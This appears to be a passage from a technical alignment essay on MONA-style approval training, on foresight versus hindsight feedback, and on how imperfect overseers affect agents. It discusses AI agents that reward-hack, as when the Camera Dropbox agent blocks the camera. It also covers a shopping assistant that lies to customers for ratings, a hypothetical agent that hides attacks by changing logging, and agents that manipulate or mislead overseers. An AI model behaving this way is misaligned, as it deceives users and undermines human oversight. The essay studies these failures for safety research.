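A model can fail a consistency check even when each overseer's forecasts are consistent. Suppose one overseer gives $P$ a probability of 0.9 and $Q$ given $P$ a probability of 0.9, and another gives 0.1 for each. Their forecasts for both events together are then 0.81 and 0.01. A model that learns the averages will predict 0.5 for $P$, 0.5 for $Q$ given $P$, and 0.41 for both together, which breaks the conditional rule because the product of the first two is 0.25.

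Training a model to be consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. They warn that a model trained on consistency checks could learn to pass them without forecasting better.

### Checking how beliefs change

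Another test uses the way an overseer's estimate changes over time. A rational forecaster can change their mind often, but should on average become more certain by a matching amount. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this into a statistical test. For a series of probabilities $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$, they define movement and uncertainty reduction as

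$$m=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2,\qquad r=\pi_0(1-\pi_0)-\pi_T(1-\pi_T).$$

The two must be equal on average for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule. Over one period, the difference between them simplifies to

$$(2\pi_t-1)(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1}).$$

A rational forecaster's next estimate equals the current one on average, because they would already have adjusted for any change they expected. The difference between movement in the estimates and the reduction in uncertainty therefore averages zero. An overseer whose estimates keep alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 accumulates movement without becoming more certain, and will eventually fail the test.

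The 2019 working paper applies the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Prices in a large sports betting market came close to passing the test after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. Random noise in answers also increases movement, so a language model that gives a different estimate each time it is asked can appear to overreact to evidence.

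Developers could use the test on an overseer who records an estimate, studies the plan without watching the agent carry it out, and updates the estimate several times. Watching the agent work would let realized outcomes influence the updates.

The test misses errors that don't affect how beliefs change. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that beliefs can pass even if they are based on a wrong but coherent picture of the world, or if the person holding them ignores a piece of evidence. The test also can't detect a mistaken update from exactly 0.5, because $2\pi_t-1$ is then zero. An overseer could move from 0.5 to 0.75 after studying every plan and never fail. For forecasts of returns, the overseer would have to state the variance of each forecast as well as its mean, because large movements might be normal for a quantity with a wide range.

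Adding the final outcome would reveal many of the missed errors. If an overseer gives 0.8 to plans that succeed 60% of the time, the expected movement from 0.8 to the result is 0.28, the same as the squared error calculated earlier, but the initial uncertainty is only 0.16. Without the outcome, the overseer's estimates may not reveal this difference.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related test to language models, measuring how well a model's initial belief predicts the change in that belief after further reasoning or new evidence. A positive score means that high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall, so the model is probably favoring its initial belief. The test could identify an AI overseer that becomes more confident after long deliberation but no more accurate. It would miss a bias that raises the first and last estimates equally.

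### When only the ranking matters

A short-sighted agent takes the highest-scoring action in its current situation, so many calibration errors do no harm. Adding the same amount to every score, or applying any other increasing function to all of them, doesn't change the choice. An agent using the underconfident model still chooses a plan scored at 0.7 over one scored at 0.5. The optimizer's curse can also be harmless. If all ten actions are worth 0.5, an overrated one is as good a choice as any other.

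The agent chooses badly when the overseer's errors differ enough between actions to change which one scores highest. If the overseer gives 0.8 to a plan worth 0.6 and correctly gives 0.7 to another, the agent takes the worse plan and loses 0.1. Overestimates are especially dangerous because training leads the agent towards overestimated actions, whereas underestimates only cause it to miss good ones. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) therefore reports a version of the Brier score that counts only overestimates. Calculating it requires success rates from completed attempts, which a developer who sees no outcomes doesn't have.

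The size of a score also matters when training adds it to an immediate reward. Suppose both overseers with independent clues give plan B 0.7 but disagree about plan A, so the model scores A at 0.5. Plan A also earns an immediate reward of 0.25. The agent chooses A because its total is 0.75, compared with 0.70 for B. With correct probabilities, B's total would be 0.845 and A's would still be 0.75, so the agent would choose B. The same problem can arise when developers compare a score with a fixed threshold, for example to decide whether the agent should stop and ask for help.

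In difficult research tasks, every available action may have only a small chance of success, so the agent needs a model that can rank these small chances. Squared error penalizes a prediction of 1% when the target is 3% the same as a prediction of 50% when the target is 52%. A logarithmic loss penalizes the first error about 16 times as heavily as the second. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) likewise finds that logarithmic rewards are more sensitive to low-probability forecasts, while the Brier reward varies more smoothly across the range. Developers can choose between these losses without seeing any outcomes, because both can use the overseer's probability as the target.

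## How much capability is given up

A well-chosen loss helps a foresight model rank actions as the overseer would, but an agent rewarded by the model can do only as well as that ranking allows. In the best case, the agent gives up no capability. Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about the MONA objective, both assuming that approval equals the true value of some policy.

Theorem C.3 concerns ideal approval. The approval for an action is the expected value of the state it leads to, if an optimal policy $\pi^*$ takes over from there:

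$$r^A(s_t,a)=\mathbb{E}\,V_{\pi^*}(s_{t+1})$$

With this approval, an agent that maximizes $r^I+r^A$ one step at a time follows an optimal policy, because substituting the approval into the MONA objective gives the formula for ordinary reinforcement learning.

"Optimal" here refers to the reward that the environment gives. In Camera Dropbox, ideal approval for the first move towards the camera is 1.76, so an agent trained on it would block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by calculating the approval values from the reward they intended. The theorem shows that one-step optimization doesn't in itself limit what an agent can achieve, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone can supply ideal approval.

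Theorem C.4 replaces the optimal policy with that of an expert, $\pi$, who may be far from perfect. Approval is now the true value of the next state if the expert finishes the task. The agent therefore takes the action with the highest $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and leaving the rest to the expert. The expert's own choices are among the options, so the agent's action has at least as high a $Q_\pi$ as the expert's. The policy improvement theorem then implies that the agent's expected return from every state is at least as high as the expert's.

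Suppose an expert programmer knows the right move at each of ten steps but slips 10% of the time, and each slip lowers the score by 0.1. The expert then loses 0.1 per task on average. An agent that imitates the expert copies the slips, while an agent that chooses the action the expert values most at each step makes none. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a zero-step improvement on the expert and MONA as a one-step improvement.

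One step of improvement can miss a plan that requires two departures from what the expert usually does. Suppose the usual route is worth 1, and a better plan worth 2 begins with two unusual steps. If the expert would abandon the plan after the first step and end up with 0.5, the approval for that step is 0.5, so the agent never takes it. An overseer could instead rate the first step by assuming the agent will continue the plan, but would then have to predict the second step.

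### What errors in the scores cost

Real scores are never exactly right. Let $f(s,a)$ be the whole score for an action, including its immediate reward, and suppose that it is always within $e$ of $Q_\pi(s,a)$. If the agent takes action $a$ because it has the highest score, then for any alternative $a'$

$$Q_\pi(s,a)\ \ge\ f(s,a)-e\ \ge\ f(s,a')-e\ \ge\ Q_\pi(s,a')-2e.$$

Each choice is therefore at most $2e$ worse than the best one available, and so at most $2e$ worse than the expert's. To add up the losses over a task of $T$ steps, imagine that the agent makes the first few choices and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected return by the average of $Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)-V_\pi(s_t)$. Moving it from the first step to the last gives

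$$V_{\text{agent}}(s_1)-V_\pi(s_1)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)-V_\pi(s_t)\,\big]\ \ge\ -2eT.$$

If scores can be off by 0.01, an agent's return of 0.90 on the ten-step route in Camera Dropbox could fall by up to 0.20. Long tasks need much more accurate scores, because keeping the possible loss below 0.1 over 100 steps requires every score to be within 0.0005 of the truth.

The bound describes the worst case, in which every step offers two nearly equal options and the errors make the worse one score higher. An action that is better than its rivals by more than $2e$ always gets the highest score. The agent may also gain by avoiding the expert's mistakes, and it beats the expert if those mistakes lose more than $2e$ per step on average in the situations the agent meets.

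A developer who sees no outcomes can't measure $e$, because it includes the overseer's own distance from the truth.

The agent doesn't need accurate scores if they put the right action on top. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition. Let $h$ be everything the agent has seen so far, $\mathcal{A}_{S}(h)$ the set of actions that maximize the rewards for individual steps, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h)$ the set that maximize the expected final result. Their Proposition 5.1 states that every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the final result if and only if

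$$\mathcal{A}_{S}(h)\subseteq\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h)\quad\text{for every }h.$$

Wu et al. add up the step rewards over the rest of the task. Only the current step's score counts for a MONA agent, so the condition is that every action with the highest score must be one of the best. A tie for the top score between a good action and a worse one violates this condition.

This condition allows any error in the scores as long as the best action still scores highest. If an overseer's favourite action is right 95% of the time, independently at each step, it is right at all 50 steps of a task only about 8% of the time. Most tasks can be completed despite some mistakes, so an agent can fail the condition and still do well. Wu and colleagues also warn that a score based only on the latest observation can leave out earlier evidence that changes an action's value. An overseer who reads only the last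 page of an agent's log could easily make this mistake.

In Camera Dropbox, outcome-blind approval is meant to break the condition if "final result" means measured reward, because blocking the camera is then the best opening move. The condition is worth meeting only if "final result" means the result the designers want.

### Good strategies that nobody foresees

Better estimates can't recover a good plan if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who agreed with them would have rated it below ordinary moves, and a more faithful foresight model would have matched that rating more closely. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be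 difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

As in the four-premise argument, a payoff the overseer doesn't foresee earns no approval, whether it comes from an exploit or a brilliant idea. In Go, ordinary reinforcement learning can safely pursue both kinds of payoff because the rules define winning perfectly. When the reward may be wrong, people can't reliably tell whether a strategy they don't understand is a discovery or exploits a mistake in the reward.

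How much this matters depends on the mix of surprises. Suppose ordinary training would always find an unforeseen strategy, and outcome-blind training never would. A good one would gain $G$ compared with the best strategy the overseer understands, and a harmful one would lose $L$. If a share $b$ of them are harmful, hiding outcomes is worthwhile when

$$bL>(1-b)G,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad b>\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

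In Camera Dropbox, the exploit returns 1.75 and the intended route 0.90. If the designers had wanted both boxes in the hole, giving up the longer route would lose them 0.85. They wanted only one, so the longer route is worth −0.25 to them, which is 1.15 less than the intended route. With these figures, hiding outcomes is better on average if more than 42.5% of unforeseen strategies are harmful. If the harm were 100 times the gain, the threshold would be about 1%. Farquhar and colleagues make the same judgment informally. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, which can do only limited harm, and see it as preparation for much more capable ones.

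### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes expects highly capable AI trained this way to lose far more than an occasional brilliant move. Such an agent tries only to propose a next step that the overseer will rate highly. It does not have the goal of making its project succeed, so the project's direction has to come entirely from the overseer's ratings.

Byrnes doubts that overseers know enough to do this. For example, an agent designing an aircraft might propose asking a bolt supplier how hot its factory gets when tempering steel. The question may be excellent, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't tell. The overseer also has to rate it above perhaps a million similar questions that would achieve nothing. He thinks a reliable audit could require the overseer to redo much of the project.

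The overseer also has difficulty judging steps that gather information. Suppose the agent says it is unsure about a rule on laser safety and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The purchase is useful only if the agent really is unsure, which the overseer can't observe. The overseer can therefore reward the purchase only according to how much it would help a typical agent in this position.

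Byrnes bases these expectations on a future kind of AI that plans with a learned model of the world, and cautions that they might not apply to language models. In 2023 he thought that the systems of that time might lose no capability, or even gain some.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss the same trade-off as Byrnes, though they don't answer him by name. They accept that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition". They argue that it can still produce agents well above human level, because an agent can do better than the expert whose values it maximizes (Theorem C.4) and because people find it easier to evaluate a plan than to devise one and carry it out.

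Theorem C.4 doesn't settle the matter, because Byrnes disputes its assumption that the values are correct. He expects the error $e$ in the bound to grow during a project as the agent learns things that the overseer hasn't. If the error grew in proportion to the number of steps already taken, doubling the length of a project would roughly quadruple the possible loss. The second reason addresses his point more directly, since it amounts to claiming that overseers make only small errors when somebody else has done the planning.

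An AI overseer might also have more context than the busy human manager Byrnes imagines, because it can read the agent's whole log before each rating, though it still couldn't be sure what the agent knows. How much capability is given up therefore depends on how well judges can foresee what a proposed step will achieve, which researchers can measure.

### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

In Heath's pilot study, the agent with the best learned approval never used the exploit but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for agents with exact approval. Its average true return was −0.363. An agent that wanders for all 50 steps without pushing a box into the hole gets −0.50, so the agent with learned approval had learned very little.

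The classifiers that supplied this approval were simple logistic models fitted to 512 examples, and most of Heath's configurations had only one run each. The agent also trained for about 1/650 as many steps as the agents with exact approval, which might also have done badly after so few steps. The gap between 11.9% and 99.9% therefore doesn't measure how much capability is lost when approval is imperfect.

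The experiment also doesn't test an imitator trained without outcomes, since the classifiers learned from outcomes. A developer could test one by having an overseer rate the same 512 examples without seeing the endings, then training agents on both kinds of approval for a million steps.

### Predicting which research ideas will work

Studies of research ideas measure foresight more directly. People or models judge an idea before anyone tries it, and the researchers compare those judgments with the results.

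In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned research ideas about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system had written 24. Each project took about 100 hours. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the results. Si and colleagues compared these scores with those that similar reviewers had given the ideas beforehand.

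| Source of idea | Expected effectiveness (1–10) | Effectiveness after execution | Overall score before | Overall score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI system | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work began, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be 1.17 points more effective than the human ideas. Afterwards, they rated them 0.66 points lower, although with so few projects this difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference was statistically significant. An overseer with the same bias would steer an agent towards its own attractive proposals over ordinary human methods.

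Si and colleagues also found that reviewers' scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. The reviewers' scores before execution therefore gave little useful guidance about which AI ideas to pursue. This would be a problem even for an agent choosing only among its own ideas, whereas an equal overestimate of all of them would do no harm.

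In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 experts which of two published ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 difficult pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Even the best expert on each topic, identified from the answers to these same questions, reached only 60.0%. Experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea had performed worse.

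Models did much better after training on recorded results. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the winners of 6,000 earlier comparisons. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, did the same with a much smaller model, using about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards.

| Study | Judge | Trained on recorded results for this task? | Correct |
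|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Majority of five experts | No | 48.9% |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a paper search | Yes | 64.4% |
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 pairs | GPT-4.1 | No | about 52% |
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 pairs | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a paper search | Yes | 77% |
| Mule and colleagues, 869 pairs | GPT-5 | No | 61.1% |
| Mule and colleagues, 869 pairs | Fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters | Yes | 77.1% |

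The gap of 16 to 25 percentage points in the larger tests is the clearest evidence of how much a judge loses by never learning from results. But it probably overstates how little the models knew at first. Wen and colleagues asked each model twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, so a score of 52% shows some foresight.

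Developers may not have to give up all of this improvement. The results came from other people's published experiments and did not depend on what the agent did in training, so a foresight model that learned from them would pass the counterfactual test for blindness. But some published methods may have scored well by exploiting weaknesses in a benchmark, and the model could learn to favour those methods.

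Newer models can predict a good deal without any such training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja et al., 2026) tested five recent models. Each model received a working program, its score on a machine-learning task and a proposed change to the code, then predicted the new score before seeing any result. Across 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49, so they shared about half of their variation with the actual results. It predicted the direction of the score change correctly 82% of the time. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an $R^2$ of 0.13 and got 69% of the directions right.

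Bansal and colleagues show what this would mean for choosing among many ideas. If predictions and results follow a simple normal distribution, the idea that a judge ranks first achieves on average $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the gain from the best idea, measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5, that is

$$\sqrt{0.49}=0.70.$$

An agent that followed its advice would give up about 30% of the available gain at each choice. With Kimi K3 as the judge, it would give up 64%.

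The real loss could be larger. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would lower the score, and a judge can probably tell a harmful change from a helpful one more easily than it can rank several promising ones. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. The $R^2$ for Opus 5.5 was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while the $R^2$ for GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. All five models underestimated large changes, but this matters less for an agent that only needs a ranking.

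Judging whether an explanation is plausible seems to be a separate skill from predicting success. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 identified the mechanism behind a future scientific advance 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when leading models predicted whether an advance would occur, they were right only 43.5% to 52.6% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Whether an advance occurs depends partly on who works on it, so predicting that is harder than predicting whether a given step will help. The result is still a reason not to trust an AI overseer's foresight because its explanations are good.

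However, an agent doesn't have to plan a whole project without feedback. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems and read each result before designing the next. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the scores of human experts with less than half the computing time. An outcome-blind method allows this, because the agent and the overseer can both use the results of earlier experiments when they choose and judge the next one. The overseer can revise the plan after each experiment, whereas the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had to judge 100 hours of work at once. But *TasteVal* tested finished models, so its results don't show that an overseer's predictions could have taught the same skill.

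### Judging steps of reasoning

Mathematics allows a closer comparison between labels from judges and labels from outcomes, because researchers can apply both to the same solution steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained to score steps using three kinds of label. For rollout labels, another model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the label depended on whether the answers were right. The second kind came from a language model that judged whether each step was correct, and the third came from an existing set of human judgments.

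They then tested how well the models found the first mistake in a solution and chose the best of eight finished solutions. The score for finding mistakes combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Finding mistakes (0–100) | Correct answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
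| Human judges | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding mistakes, even though there were the fewest of them. The rollout labels were noisy because a model can reach the right answer after a wrong step, or the wrong answer after a right one. Rollout labels were slightly better for choosing among finished solutions, but none of the three kinds of label did as well as taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

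The first test favours the judges because it checks whether a step is correct, which is what they labelled. A foresight model has to predict whether a step will be useful, which is closer to what a rollout estimates. Zhang and colleagues also draw this distinction. The second test is therefore more relevant to approval, and on that test the difference between outcome labels and human labels was only one percentage point.

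Outcome labels can do much better with a different training method. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to examine a solution step by step and then predict whether the final answer was right, rewarding only the prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model's score for finding mistakes rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Checking the steps helped the model predict correctly, so rewarding correct predictions also improved the checking. Outcomes can therefore be useful for training a judge, and the poor result for rollouts came from how Zhang and colleagues used them.

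The same method helped much less with agents that use tools, raising accuracy at finding an agent's first bad step from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues expect weaker gains when the correctness of individual steps doesn't closely determine success. An outcome-blind judge may therefore give up less in agent tasks than in mathematics, although both kinds of judge missed the first bad step about half the time.

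Developers who aren't worried about exploits can train on both an overseer's judgments and realized outcomes. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that adds a judge's score for each step to the reward for the final outcome, and cites earlier work in which this combination consistently did better than outcomes alone. This system's judge sees what happened immediately after each step. The earlier result supports using step judgments, but it doesn't show how well an agent would do without the outcome reward.

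In very long tasks, the final outcome may reveal little about the early steps anyway. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models a process in which each stage blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work. If a fraction $\eta$ of the signal survives each stage, its initial strength is $\Delta^2$ and there are $n$ recorded attempts, a developer can evaluate a step from final outcomes only if it is within about

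$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

stages of the end. With 10,000 attempts, a signal strength of 0.2 and 85% of the signal surviving each stage, this distance is about 47 stages. Ten times as many attempts would extend it by only 14. Hiding outcomes from a foresight model costs almost nothing for steps beyond that distance, because the outcomes contain too little information to improve its scores.

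The distance depends heavily on how quickly the signal fades. If 90% of the signal survives each stage, the distance grows from 47 stages to 72. In Camera Dropbox, a box in front of the camera stays there unless the agent moves it, so the signal hardly fades and the value of even the first move can be learned from outcomes. Outcome labels are most informative about early steps in tasks like this, where early actions have lasting effects. A developer who hides the labels in these tasks therefore gives up the most information about good plans as well as exploits.

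## When the agent learns to raise the overseer's expectations

An agent can change what the overseer expects, which is probably the most serious objection to rewarding predictions. If the agent explains an action before the overseer rates it, a more persuasive explanation raises the approval even if the action is no better. Theorem 3.1 allows for this, since a MONA agent keeps an incentive to control its own approval. Hiding outcomes makes the problem worse in one way, because an overseer who never sees results may never find out that an explanation was misleading.

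### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the objection a mathematical form. They consider a person who talks to an AI adviser and then acts on the advice. Let $z$ be the person's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the real state of the world. $EU(s,z)$ is the utility to expect if the world is in state $s$ and the person acts as their state of mind leads them to. The foresight value and the hindsight value are

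$$V_{\text{fore}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hind}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

where $b$ is the person's beliefs about the world and $P^W$ is the estimate of a separate world model.

The adviser's message affects $z$. In the hindsight value, $z$ determines only what the person does. In the foresight value, $z$ also determines how well they expect their action to turn out, so the adviser can raise the value just by making the person more optimistic.

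Liang and colleagues therefore train on ratings given in hindsight. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the person does next and how it turns out, so no real person has to experience the results of bad advice. The evaluator sees this simulation before giving a rating.

This works only if the simulator is shielded from the adviser's message. In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Option C has it and costs $1,438, while option B costs $1,010 and its resolution is unspecified. Suppose an 8K television is worth $2,000 to the customer and any other television is worth nothing. If the simulator gives B a probability $q$ of having 8K resolution, the simulated gain in dollars from buying B is

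$$2000q-1010.$$

Buying C gains $562, so B looks better only if $q$ is above about 0.79.

If the simulator's prompt includes the conversation, the adviser may be able to raise $q$ from 0.2 to 0.9 by claiming that B has 8K resolution. B's simulated gain would then rise from −$610 to $790, and the adviser would get a high rating for a lie even though the evaluator saw a simulated outcome. Leaving the conversation out of the prompt keeps $q$ at 0.2 whatever the adviser claims.

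Liang and colleagues argue that a shielded simulator can be inaccurate without giving the adviser a reason to distort its predictions. But some inaccuracies could still reward lying. If the simulator mistakenly put $q$ at 0.9, the adviser would gain by getting the customer to buy B, and a false claim might be the easiest way to do it.

### A shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings

In the shopping task, the assistant sees the prices and features of three products, while the customer, who requires one particular feature, has to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training data. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a product with the feature, it is the lowest price among such products divided by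 the price paid.

The results for one assistant, Llama-2-7B, were:

| Feedback used in training | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. The third row suggests the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate.

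These figures come from a training method that keeps generating and scoring new answers. With a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, utility under immediate feedback was −0.51. The assistant therefore misled customers more when it could keep searching for answers that scored well.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another assistant, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each participant chatted with one version, decided whether to buy a product and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

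| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An overseer who relied on the immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

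This is strong evidence that training on expectations can go wrong, but the participants were in an unusually weak position. Only the assistant could see the table of facts that would have exposed its false claims. An overseer with access to that table could have caught them without seeing an outcome. Developers can remove much of this disadvantage by giving the overseer the same documents as the agent. That doesn't help with claims nobody can look up, such as predictions of how customers will react to a new product.

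Simulated hindsight also failed to reveal some deception. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and both a $950 model and a $770 model had them. The assistant trained on simulated hindsight presented the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The simulation showed that the purchase met the requirement, but not that another dishwasher would have met it for $180 less.

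### When hindsight is the greater risk

Farquhar and colleagues reply that telling people what they want to hear is a single-step hack, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They think single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. They warn that hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step hacks, as rollouts with a frozen model did in their loan experiment. They would keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight, which helps people judge work they couldn't evaluate unaided.

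The shopping study weakens the claim that single-step hacks are easy to catch, which holds only when the overseer has the relevant facts. Someone with the product table could easily detect a false statement about a television, but the participants didn't have the table and couldn't detect it.

Hindsight can do worse than foresight when the result is misleading. Suppose a computer network suffers 10 successful attacks a month. An agent can repair a flaw, which reduces the number to 4, or change a logging setting, which hides 9 of the 10 attacks from the log. The overseer doesn't know about this effect of the setting.

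| Action | Attacks the overseer predicts | Attacks visible in the simulated log | Attacks that really happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaw | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Change the logging setting | 10 | 1 | 10 |

An agent rewarded based on the overseer's prediction repairs the flaw, whereas one rewarded after simulated hindsight changes the setting, even if the simulator is perfectly accurate and is given none of the agent's writing. In the television example, the lie earns a reward under foresight but is discovered in hindsight, because anyone can check whether a television has 8K resolution.

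The length of the task matters for a similar reason. Liang and colleagues prove that showing the evaluator more simulated steps brings their judgment closer to the true long-run value. If the simulation covers $N$ steps, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and rewards lie between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, the error from cutting it short is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}.$$

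With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. But the proof assumes that the evaluator can recognise a good result. In the network example, a longer simulation only adds months with an almost empty log. Longer simulations also give a multi-step exploit more time to succeed before the evaluator gives a rating.

It also matters who acts inside the simulation. The shopping assistant only gives advice, and a simulated customer takes every later action. In a long project, the agent itself would have to act in the simulation, where it could carry out the later steps of an exploit. Simulated hindsight is therefore most attractive for short pieces of advice whose results are easy to check. Foresight is safer when the agent keeps acting and can affect how its success is measured.

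### Whether approval only moves the problem

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the whole approach in a 2020 essay, which Farquhar and colleagues cite. He argued that short-sighted training doesn't in itself rule out any behaviour, because an equivalent set-up with ordinary rewards always exists. Let $M(s,a)$ be the complete score for an action, and define a reward

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

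where $s'$ is the next state. An agent that plans ahead to maximize this reward values each action at exactly $M(s,a)$, because the value of the next state cancels the second term. It therefore behaves like a short-sighted agent trained on $M$.

In Camera Dropbox, the first move of the intended route scores 0.90 and the best score available afterwards is 0.91, so with no discounting the equivalent reward is −0.01. For the first move towards the camera, it is 0.88 − 0.89 = −0.01. Both are the ordinary penalty for taking a step. Converting the approval back into rewards recovers the reward the designers intended, with no credit for the exploit.

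Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, replied in the comments that he saw no reason to make the conversion, since the overseer has already worked out how much credit each action deserves and the agent would have to work it out again. His main argument was that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic strategy the best one, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to. He gave the example of a game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles instead of racing, which a person asked about each action wouldn't have approved. Ngo thought that a person giving rewards could stop bad behaviour equally well if they watched just as closely.

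Farquhar and colleagues later compared MONA with ordinary training, using the same step rewards for both. Only the ordinarily trained agents learned multi-step hacks, which supports Shah on one point. Ngo's equivalence doesn't contradict this result, because it requires giving the two kinds of agent different rewards.

The objection about manipulation is harder to answer. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to spread pro-AI propaganda across many paragraphs. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, the propaganda may influence the overseer and raise the paragraph's score. A less detailed prediction would protect the overseer from the propaganda, but the overseer then couldn't judge plans that depend on details, such as which nuts and bolts a rocket will need months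 later.

An agent could avoid the second problem by attaching its design and explaining why it needs those bolts. The overseer could then check the reasoning instead of predicting every detail. But the explanation also gives the agent another way to persuade the overseer.

Shah initially suggested that the overseer could watch a whole episode before rating its actions. Ngo objected that if a series of actions manipulated the overseer into admiring the final state, the overseer would give every action in the series higher approval. MONA's rule against approval based on observed consequences is consistent with Ngo's objection.

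Shah and Ngo eventually agreed on the source of their disagreement. Shah assumed an overseer more capable than the agent, such as a person with AI assistants. He conceded that if the agent were more capable, short-sighted training might offer little or no advantage. Ngo doubted that even a more capable overseer could give useful approval without estimating the consequences of plans, including manipulative ones.

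Training on approval therefore removes only part of the manipulation problem. An agent no longer benefits from a later success that the overseer had no reason to expect, but it can still benefit from persuading the overseer that an action is useful.

### Overseers who see only part of what happened

An agent can also mislead an overseer by leaving things out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only some of what an agent did and have to guess the rest. Training on their ratings maximizes the return they infer, which may differ from the true return.

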